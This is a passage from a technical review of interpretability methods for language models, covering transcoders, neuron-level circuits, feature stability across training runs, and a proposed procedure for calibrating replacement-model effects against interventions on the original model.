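In public comments on the work, one reader asked for inputs, such as values other than +1 and −1, on which the CLT's outputs are wrong. This reader cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. If one model multiplied by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, their answers would always agree, although their circuits would differ.

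The intervention on e₁ suggests that the difference matters in practice even when the answers always agree. If someone changes an intermediate result in one of the two multiplication procedures, the other may have no such result to change. People use circuits in large part to predict the outcome of such changes.

Another reader thought the licence example might simply show a CLT missing one feature. The researchers replied that this was their point, because the loss encourages CLTs to miss features in middle layers. A single example can't show that the misses are systematic, and the researchers said they were working on more examples.

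They also suggested several changes to CLT training, none of which they had tested systematically. They thought the most promising was to add up the lengths of a feature's write vectors instead of joining the vectors and measuring the length of the result, so that the penalty for N vectors grows roughly with N rather than √N. A commenter who had tried something like this on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers, and found the training harder to tune. The difference may have been small because tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature gets about the same penalty however its write vectors are measured.

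Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, and training would take much less compute. Such a CLT could still skip steps within five layers, but not jump from the first layer to the last.

### Building circuits from neurons

Studying the original model's neurons directly avoids the risk that a surrogate computes something else. But researchers moved away from neurons partly because circuits made of them seemed too large. For instance, in Marks and colleagues' experiment on subject-verb agreement, a circuit needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of a small model's performance.

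*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like this put neurons at a disadvantage. Earlier work often used the entries of an MLP's output vector as its "neurons". The entries of the middle vector are a more natural choice, because the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each of them separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

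They also selected the neurons using relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass, instead of integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between two inputs. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on two tests. When they replaced the activation of each neuron outside this set with its average, the model still preferred the correct verb form about as strongly as before. When they did this to the 200 neurons instead, the preference almost vanished. They ran both tests in the original model, so a flaw in the gradients could make the circuit larger than necessary but couldn't make it look better than it is.

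Arora and colleagues found that circuits made from SAE features were about as small as circuits made from neurons. They compared the two on a simple grammatical task, and used SAEs rather than transcoders. They also studied prompts that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

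Such a circuit has no replacement error in its MLPs, but it is useful only if people can understand the neurons. This raises the question of what a transcoder adds.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features in 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they replace. These MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the input:

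aᵢ = σ(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x)

A strongly active neuron responds mainly to one direction, u + g if its activation is positive and u − g if it is negative. Each neuron is therefore counted as two units, one for each sign.

A transcoder feature is called a neuron feature here if its read and write directions both have cosine similarity above a threshold with those of the same neuron. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary but activate often. With the 0.7 threshold, they made up between 14% and 59% of active features in the second half of the model, and more than 40% in nine of the 13 transcoders. They generally made up a smaller share in early layers.

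To find out which features behave like the original MLP, the researchers compared Jacobians. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature:

J_g = Σ dₖ rₖᵀ

where dₖ is the feature's write direction and rₖ its read direction. They could therefore compute the sum for neuron features and for other features separately, and take the cosine similarity of each with the MLP's Jacobian. The results are for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

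| Features included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All active features | About 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | About 0.3 |
| All other features | About 0.05 |

No sparse surrogate could get a similarity close to 1, so 0.3 is not as poor as it looks. With 47 active features, the surrogate's Jacobian responds to at most 47 independent directions out of 2,560. If the MLP responded equally strongly to all 2,560, the best possible similarity would be √(47/2,560), or about 0.14. Real MLPs respond more strongly to some directions, so the limit is higher. A more useful comparison is with the MLP itself, reduced to its strongest neurons so that it has as many neurons as the transcoder has active features. Across six transcoders for Gemma 3 models, the reduced MLP scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers.

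Neuron features have an advantage partly because of how they are defined. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms from individual neurons, so features that copy neurons necessarily match some of those terms. The low score of the other features is more informative, because if they captured concepts that the MLP spreads over several neurons, they should also match the Jacobian, even without resembling any one neuron. Olah's argument about superposition gives no reason to expect otherwise, since such a concept would produce a large singular value in the Jacobian when it is active.

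Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two open CLTs. Features that wrote more of their output to later layers were less similar to neurons at their own layer, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers don't reflect the original model's computation. But a feature that correctly summarises the work of several layers would have little reason to resemble one neuron, so the same pattern could appear if the connections did reflect that computation.

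### Even an identical architecture can learn something else

Surrogates also diverge for reasons other than sparsity. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new MLPs without a sparsity penalty to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The copies had the same architecture as the original, but some had fewer neurons.

| Neurons in the copy | Original neurons with a close match |
|---|---|
| 10,240 (same as the original) | 72.6% |
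| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The widest copy left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, and the narrowest left 15.2%. An error of 15% would be respectable for a transcoder, yet the narrowest copy reproduced almost none of the original's neurons. It was too narrow to match more than an eighth of them, but it matched far fewer than that.

A copy can approximate a neuron's effect without having a matching neuron. In the original, neuron 4300 is active on opening brackets around asides. The copy with 2,560 neurons has no similar neuron, and its neuron for brackets before citations writes in the wrong direction. Instead, several neurons for other punctuation push the output in the right direction, chiefly one for em dashes, which tends to be active on the same tokens as neuron 4300. The copy would therefore respond differently from the original if someone intervened on the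 em-dash neuron.

Transcoders seem to recover a known computation better than SAEs do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model designed so that each MLP output is the sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The average cosine similarity between these vectors and the closest learned ones was 52.6% higher for a transcoder than for an SAE, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. However, the model's built-in sparsity suits a transcoder, and the test compares only the features' output vectors, not the inputs that activate them.

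### Which features come back when training is repeated?

If a transcoder feature reflects something in the original model, it should reappear in a transcoder trained from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature with closely matching read and write directions.

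| Features in the transcoder | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest transcoder, 78% of the stable features were neuron features, compared with 48% in the largest. Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. Most of the features that weren't neuron features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, which suggests that training had little influence on their final directions.

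Neuron features account for most of the stability in most of the TopK transcoders tested, but not in JumpReLU, which many of the open transcoders and Anthropic's CLTs use. The paper's abstract doesn't mention this exception. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the stable features were something else. The researchers don't know what these features are.

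In the Jacobian comparisons, which used JumpReLU transcoders, the other features contributed little. If this also holds for the JumpReLU transcoders trained for the stability test, many features recur in every training run without matching the MLP's slopes. The feature for p in Olah's example is a response to the data and the penalty, which are the same in every run, so we would expect it to recur from each new initialisation. A stability test can therefore rule out features that are accidents of initialisation, but not features that don't match the MLP's computation but that the training objective produces consistently.

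A transcoder's initialization can also change its features without changing its reconstruction error. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the read directions to those of real neurons, the transcoders reached the same loss faster, and the share of features whose read direction had a similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Two transcoders can therefore reconstruct an MLP about equally well while reading quite different directions from its input, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

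### Ablating the features for addition

Jacobians only describe small changes, so an example with a large one is useful. Other researchers had traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Zeroing these neurons lowered the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that write to the same part of the residual stream and found 87 in the widest of the open transcoders they tried. Of these, 63 matched a neuron's write direction closely and 24 less closely.

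| Features removed from the MLP's output | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing only the 24 less similar features had no noticeable effect. The researchers conclude that these features are artefacts of incomplete training and that the causal effect comes from the neuron features.

The results only partly support that conclusion. Removing the 63 features lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, and removing the other 24 as well lowers it by another 45. If the 24 features contributed nothing, accuracy should have stayed near 75%. They may carry part of the same signal as the 63, so the model can do without them until the 63 are gone. A loss can also leave accuracy unchanged until it is large enough to change the answer. In either case, the drop to 30.6% measures the effect of removing both groups, not neuron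 features alone.

### Pruned neurons as a surrogate

If neuron features do most of the work, it is less surprising that the pruned-neuron surrogate of Shabalin and Piotrowski had a smaller output gap than transcoders, despite its larger replacement error. It keeps between 32 and 128 neurons on each token. Because its trained map W is linear, its output is

W Σ aᵢdᵢ = Σ aᵢ(Wdᵢ)

where dᵢ is a neuron's write direction. The map only changes what each neuron writes, so the surrogate is still a sparse sum of readable units, with the original's neurons deciding when each one is active.

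The output gap was smaller than with transcoders in every model the researchers compared, but the comparison somewhat favors W. They trained W to lower the KL divergence as well as the reconstruction error, and tested the transcoders without a matching adjustment. Transcoders might narrow the difference with the same short training. The result still shows that a surrogate can predict well without thousands of new features per layer.

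Transcoders are still better than neurons at some things, such as detecting common two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these phrases, including "social security". For each one, they chose the unit that best detected it and checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. It did for 75.6% of phrases with a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, and for almost none with neurons. But the results depended heavily on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with a transcoder trained to work at several widths at once and 2.6% with an ordinary one.

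Transcoders can also separate meanings that a single neuron combines. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", one neuron responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to words that sound like "red". A transcoder had features that responded only to "red", and their write directions were close to a mixture of a few neurons' write directions. In attribution graphs, some transcoders' features left less influence unexplained than an equal number of neurons did.

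It is less clear whether the original model uses these cleaner units. A common phrase is a repeated input, and training a transcoder for sparsity favours giving the phrase its own feature. The same two conditions produced the false feature in Olah's example. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure how far the original model represents the phrase and colour features.

Their evidence is also limited. Apart from brief looks at other designs, it comes from per-layer transcoders for dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and mostly from English text. They considered only strong neuron activations, and weak ones may matter too. They measured agreement with the original mainly through slopes and did not perturb the original and the replacement model side by side. A feature with a poor Jacobian score could therefore still predict the effects of larger interventions.

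## How is the error used to calibrate what gets reported?

If researchers know how far a surrogate's effects tend to differ from the original's, they could correct the effects they report, add margins of error, or leave some effects out. At present they mostly publish the error alongside their findings and check a few important claims by intervening on the original model. They don't seem to have a standard procedure for turning a measured discrepancy into a correction. Work on related methods suggests what such a procedure could look like and where it would fail.

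### What researchers publish now

Ameisen and colleagues report reconstruction errors, top-token agreement and graph scores, and they treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses. A typical hypothesis concerns a small part of a graph, for instance that one feature activates another, which makes a certain token more likely. They test it by perturbing features in the original model. False hypotheses from a poor surrogate tend to fail this test, so they mainly waste the researchers' time. But the researchers test only a small share of each graph. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a case study perturbs only a handful of feature groups. Readers have to rely on the surrogate for the rest of the graph.

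The published errors are of limited help in calibrating a claim, because they are averages over large samples of text, while a claim is about particular features on a particular prompt. The 11.5% of variance that the surrogates leave unexplained, for example, doesn't show which edges are wrong. The correlation of 0.72 between influence in a graph and the effect of an ablation is more useful. Ameisen and colleagues say that such figures help to estimate how likely an experiment is to confirm a given mechanism. This is a limited form of calibration, because it covers the chance of confirmation but not the size of the effect.

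*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* describes a larger check, on graphs built from SAE features. For each of 300 held-out conversations and three SAE designs, it compares the weights of the 40 strongest edges between layers with the changes that interventions caused, using 36,000 interventions in all. The agreement was substantial but weakened as the conversations grew from two turns to six. A single correlation for the whole method would therefore understate the agreement for short conversations and overstate it for long ones. The check also covers only the strongest edges, so it provides little evidence about weak ones.

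Barez and colleagues define two measures for comparing a method's scores with the measured effects. Intervention-effect agreement is the correlation between them. Effect-size error is the average absolute difference between them, and a low value indicates that the estimates are well calibrated. It helps to report both because a correlation can miss errors in size.

These error measurements don't test whether researchers have labelled features correctly, and an accurately measured effect is still misleading if its feature is mislabelled. Ameisen and colleagues say that the gap between their interpretation of a feature and what it really represents is another major source of error. Even for addition, where they can plot a feature's activity on every pair of two-digit numbers, they made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from text examples alone. For example, they thought one feature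 represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

### Agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on causes

The output gap is easy to measure, so it would be a convenient guide to how far to trust a replacement model's effects. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with whole language models, to learn when an open model can explain a closed one. Their "surrogate" is therefore another language model rather than a stand-in for a sublayer.

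Researchers gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families the same yes-or-no questions and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the preference changed. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variance in one model's numbers explained by a linear fit to the other's. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences.

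Calibrating by rescaling would leave more than half of the variance in the effects unexplained for a typical pair of models, whatever the multiplier, because r² already allows for the best one.

Part of the agreement on answers is superficial. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 across all the questions, but among questions with the same correct answer it fell to 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other. Both models lean towards "yes" when the answer is yes, which produces a high correlation even if their finer judgements differ. When Chlenski and colleagues took the correct answer into account, the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on causal effects narrowed, and it reversed on questions that both models got right. Agreement on answers can therefore make two models look more alike than they are. Top-token agreement could do the same if a test includes many prompts with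 an obvious next token.

Internal measurements were no more reliable for judging whether two models have the same causal effects. The open models' average attention patterns agreed closely (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention patterns explained almost none of the variance in another's deletion effects (median of 0.005). Researchers therefore need to compare the causal effects directly.

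### Correcting estimates with a single number

The closest precedent for a correction comes from attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) asks whether a few real interventions can correct those estimates.

The main experiment uses a small transformer trained on sequences from two artificial random processes. Erramilli divided its activations into 32 components, one for each combination of layer and token position, and estimated each component's effect from the gradient. He then pushed several components at once and compared the model's response with the prediction. At the larger of two strengths, the response levelled off, so the gradient overestimated it. He corrected this by multiplying every estimate by the same fitted number.

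| Strength of the intervention | R² without correction | R² with one multiplier | R² of a map fitted directly to interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

These figures are for interventions he kept out of the fitting. With only eight calibrating interventions, the average R² at the larger strength was already 0.948. A multiplier fitted on two batches of sequences worked about as well on a third, but the same processes generated all three, so this doesn't show that it would work on a different kind of data.

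Erramilli defines an estimate's calibration dimension as the number of fitted corrections it needs. The dimension is zero if the estimate is already accurate enough, one if a single multiplier is enough, and higher if, for example, different groups of components need different multipliers. If two components have an effect only when both change, no multiplier on their separate effects can reproduce it, so the estimate has to include pairs. In GPT-2, where some attention heads act as backups for others, including pairs improved the predictions. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, separate effects with a simple calibration reached an R² of 0.983 on held-out interventions, and including pairs brought no detectable improvement. Whether a simple correction is enough therefore depends on the behaviour, and can be tested on held-out interventions.

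### A procedure for replacement models

The same approach could work for a replacement model, with the surrogate's effects in place of the gradient estimates. The procedure below is a proposal based on this evidence and still needs testing on a real replacement model.

1. **Fix the claim.** Researchers decide which outcome to measure, which kind and strength of intervention to use, and which prompts the claim is about. They set some of the prompts aside for testing.
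2. **Measure the swap alone.** They put the surrogates in place without stored errors, change nothing else, and record how far the outcome moves.
3. **Run matched interventions.** They make the same change in the original and in the replacement model. The sample includes features that seem unimportant as well as ones that seem important.
4. **Fit the original's effects to the surrogate's.** If x is an effect in the replacement model and y the matching effect in the original, the best slope for a line through zero is b = Σxy / Σx².
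5. **Test the fit on the prompts set aside.** They report the slope, the spread of the errors that remain, and how often the two effects have the same sign. They do this separately for each distance in layers between the intervention and the outcome, because the discrepancies grow with distance.
6. **Correct or withhold.** They multiply each new surrogate effect by the slope, and withhold any claim whose corrected effect is smaller than twice the spread.

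The swap in step 2 provides a baseline. In the earlier basketball example, ablating the feature lowered the replacement model's logit from 8.9 to 8.2, an effect of −0.7. Comparing 8.2 with the original's 9.0 would give −0.8, which wrongly includes the −0.1 caused by the swap. A local replacement model can't supply this baseline, because its stored errors guarantee that swapping alone changes nothing. A swap that moves the outcome much further than the interventions do is also a sign that later sublayers in the uncorrected model are receiving inaccurate inputs.

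Matching the interventions in step 3 can make a large difference. *FlyHack* (2026) tests attribution methods on a visual model built from a connectome, a map of the connections in a real brain. It measures true effects by replacing the value of one connection at a time. The replacement can be zero, the connection's average value or its value on a different input, and *FlyHack* treats these as three different causal questions. When the true effects came from replacement with averages but the estimates assumed replacement with zero, the rank correlation between them averaged 0.126. When the estimates also assumed averages, it rose to 0.872. Without the match, a researcher would have blamed the method for an error in the comparison. Matching isn't always enough, though. With values from different inputs, another method, integrated gradients, reached 0.638 in one set of tests and 0.118 in the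 other.

Researchers who can intervene on the original model should directly measure the effects behind a paper's central claims, because a direct measurement is better than a corrected estimate. Calibration is for the thousands of other edges in a graph, which nobody will test one by one but which readers may still take as findings. If a few dozen paired interventions show that effects across ten layers have the wrong sign a third of the time, readers know how much to trust the untested edges that span that distance.

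### An invented example

Suppose researchers ablate five features in both the original model and the surrogate and measure the change in one logit. The table shows the effects in both models, the surrogate's effects after correction, and the remaining error (the original's effect minus the surrogate's corrected effect).

| Effect in the replacement model | Effect in the original | Corrected effect | Remaining error |
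|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.16 | −0.16 |

The slope is 2.04 / 1.31, or about 1.56, so the replacement model understates effects by roughly a third. The squares of the remaining errors add up to about 0.033. Dividing by 4 (five pairs minus one for the fitted slope) and taking the square root gives a spread of about 0.09.

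If another feature has an effect of −0.5 in the replacement model, the corrected estimate is about −0.78. Its magnitude is far more than twice the spread (0.18), so the researchers can report it. An effect of 0.1 in the replacement model becomes about 0.16, which is less than 0.18, so they can't distinguish it from zero and should withhold it. With a cut-off of one spread they would have reported it, although the one feature in the table with an effect of 0.1 in the replacement model had no effect in the original.

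The rank correlation between the first two columns is exactly 1 both before and after the correction, but the effect-size error falls from 0.24 to 0.06. Reporting only the rank correlation would hide the 0.24 error in the uncorrected effects.

Five pairs are too few for a reliable calibration. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard 95% prediction interval for the new feature is −0.78 ± 0.28, which is wider than two spreads because it allows for the small sample. A two-spread cut-off is also too loose for searching a whole graph, because about 45 of every 1,000 features with no effect in the original would pass it by chance.

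Cut-offs also change the average error, which makes published figures hard to compare. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares predicted and true changes in logits for 9,600 interventions on single features, holding the reconstruction error at its earlier value, as a local replacement model does. The standard graph's mean error was 0.084 across all interventions and 0.146 across the 4,893 whose true effect was at least 0.034. Leaving out the smallest effects raised the average because they are easy to predict with a small absolute error. A more elaborate graph, which chose its active features again after each intervention, had about twice the error on both sets. The study covers one pair of SAEs and one task, so the sizes of these errors may not apply to other SAEs or tasks, but a paper that reports an average error should state which interventions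 it includes.

### When the correction fails

A multiplier can only rescale effects the surrogate already has. Suppose the researchers try their slope of 1.56 on four prompts they had set aside.

| Effect in the replacement model | Corrected effect | Effect in the original |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.62 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| −0.2 | −0.31 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | −0.6 |

The first three predictions are good. The fourth has the wrong sign, perhaps because the feature also changes where an attention head looks, and the replacement model has no pathway for that effect. The spread on these prompts is about 0.54, six times the figure from the fitting. With a cut-off of 1.07, the researchers would have to withhold even the estimate of −0.78, because they don't yet know which features behave like the fourth and any new feature might be one of them.

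Researchers could look for a property that separates the two kinds, such as a strong influence on attention scores, and calibrate each group separately. They would need to test the grouping on new prompts, since they chose it to fit the failure. They would also have to let the original model's attention change during the paired runs, because freezing it would hide the problem.

A calibration can also fail on new kinds of prompt. Statisticians face a similar problem when they use a cheap measurement in place of an expensive one. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a language model to score other models' answers, and calibrate its scores against a small number of trusted ratings. Before relying on the calibration for a new model, they collect a few trusted ratings of that model's answers and check whether their average matches the average calibrated score. In their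 benchmark, the calibration held for three variants of the original system, but for a deliberately unhelpful one the trusted ratings averaged 0.31 below the calibrated scores. When the check fails, they either recalibrate or don't report an absolute score.

The analogy is only statistical, since a judge's score is not a causal effect inside a network, but a similar audit would suit replacement models. Before applying a slope fitted on factual questions to jailbreaks, for example, researchers could run a few paired interventions on jailbreaks and check whether the remaining errors average to zero. For claims about single features, they would also need to check the spread of the errors, because errors of +1 and −1 average to zero even though each estimate is off by 1.

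The calibration will also be biased if researchers choose interventions because they worked. Suppose the surrogate's effect is −0.6, and the original's effect is −0.4, −0.7 or −1.0 depending on the range of layers. The average, −0.7, gives a slope of about 1.2, while the largest effect, −1.0, gives about 1.7. For calibration, researchers should therefore choose the range in advance or include every range they tried.

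Success on the chosen outcome can also hide other changes. In another of Erramilli's tests, he steered a model towards a target using an estimate that he had deliberately made by combining the quantity he wanted to control with an unrelated one. The error on the target fell from 25.02 to 4.81, but the unrelated quantity moved more than twice as much as before (0.079 instead of 0.037). A slope fitted to one logit is no evidence about other outputs, so a claim that a feature affects only basketball needs measurements of other sports too.

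### Random networks as a control

An explanation can be wrong even when the calibrated effects it is built on are accurate. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some places passed by chance.

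*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and some harder ones. It includes a small demonstration using BERT, a language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many of the network's activations appeared to correlate with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes false correlations like these. Other results are harder to dismiss because they are well above chance, even though they are no better than what the same method finds in a random network.

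The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as the same architecture with random weights or the trained network with one block reset. For a replacement model, researchers would randomise the original's weights, train new surrogates, then draw attribution graphs and label the features as usual. If those graphs were just as readable, readability would be poor evidence that the trained model's graphs describe something it learned.

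A random network could still pass the calibration, because it has real causal effects that a surrogate might predict well. Supporting a claim about a learned mechanism therefore requires both the random-network control, which tests whether the explanation is specific to the trained model, and the paired interventions, which test whether the surrogate predicts the effects correctly.

Researchers can also randomise the surrogate. Shi and colleagues cite a study of SAEs whose feature directions stayed close to their random starting values. On several common evaluations, these SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. A similar control for transcoders would show how much of a good score depends on what the transcoders learned.

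*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate model and asks researchers to declare which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. In the calibration above, the questions are a set of interventions on certain prompts, the surrogates are transcoders with a multiplier, and the measure is squared error. Declaring the questions makes it harder to present a good score on easy interventions as a good score in general. A more fundamental problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations may answer all the questions equally well. Researchers then need different interventions to tell them apart, because better statistics can't.

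### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Economists usually state the assumptions under which their data support a causal conclusion. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability papers should do the same. They read ten well-known papers, including the 2024 transcoder paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some in passing. Five, including the transcoder paper, used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold.

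Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had an assumptions section, but this adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, where a section in the main text wouldn't appear. Still, they are right to distinguish a score, which describes what happened in an experiment, from an assumption, which explains why that result supports one mechanism rather than another.

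They propose that a paper should say whether its claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests. Such tests already exist for replacement models. For example, researchers can check the assumption that attention patterns don't matter in a given case by running the original model with attention free to change.

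*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that researchers name the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. For example, the earlier surrogate that responded only to "Michael" can't be told apart from the true function, which needs both names, until someone removes "Jordan" and keeps "Michael". The wording of a claim should match the evidence too. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that this intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not the claim that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

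For the feature in the invented example, a calibrated claim might read: "On factual questions about athletes, we estimate that removing this feature lowers the logit for the correct sport by 0.78, give or take 0.28. We computed the estimate with a replacement model and corrected it using paired interventions on five other features. We assume, but have not tested, that this feature doesn't act by redirecting attention."
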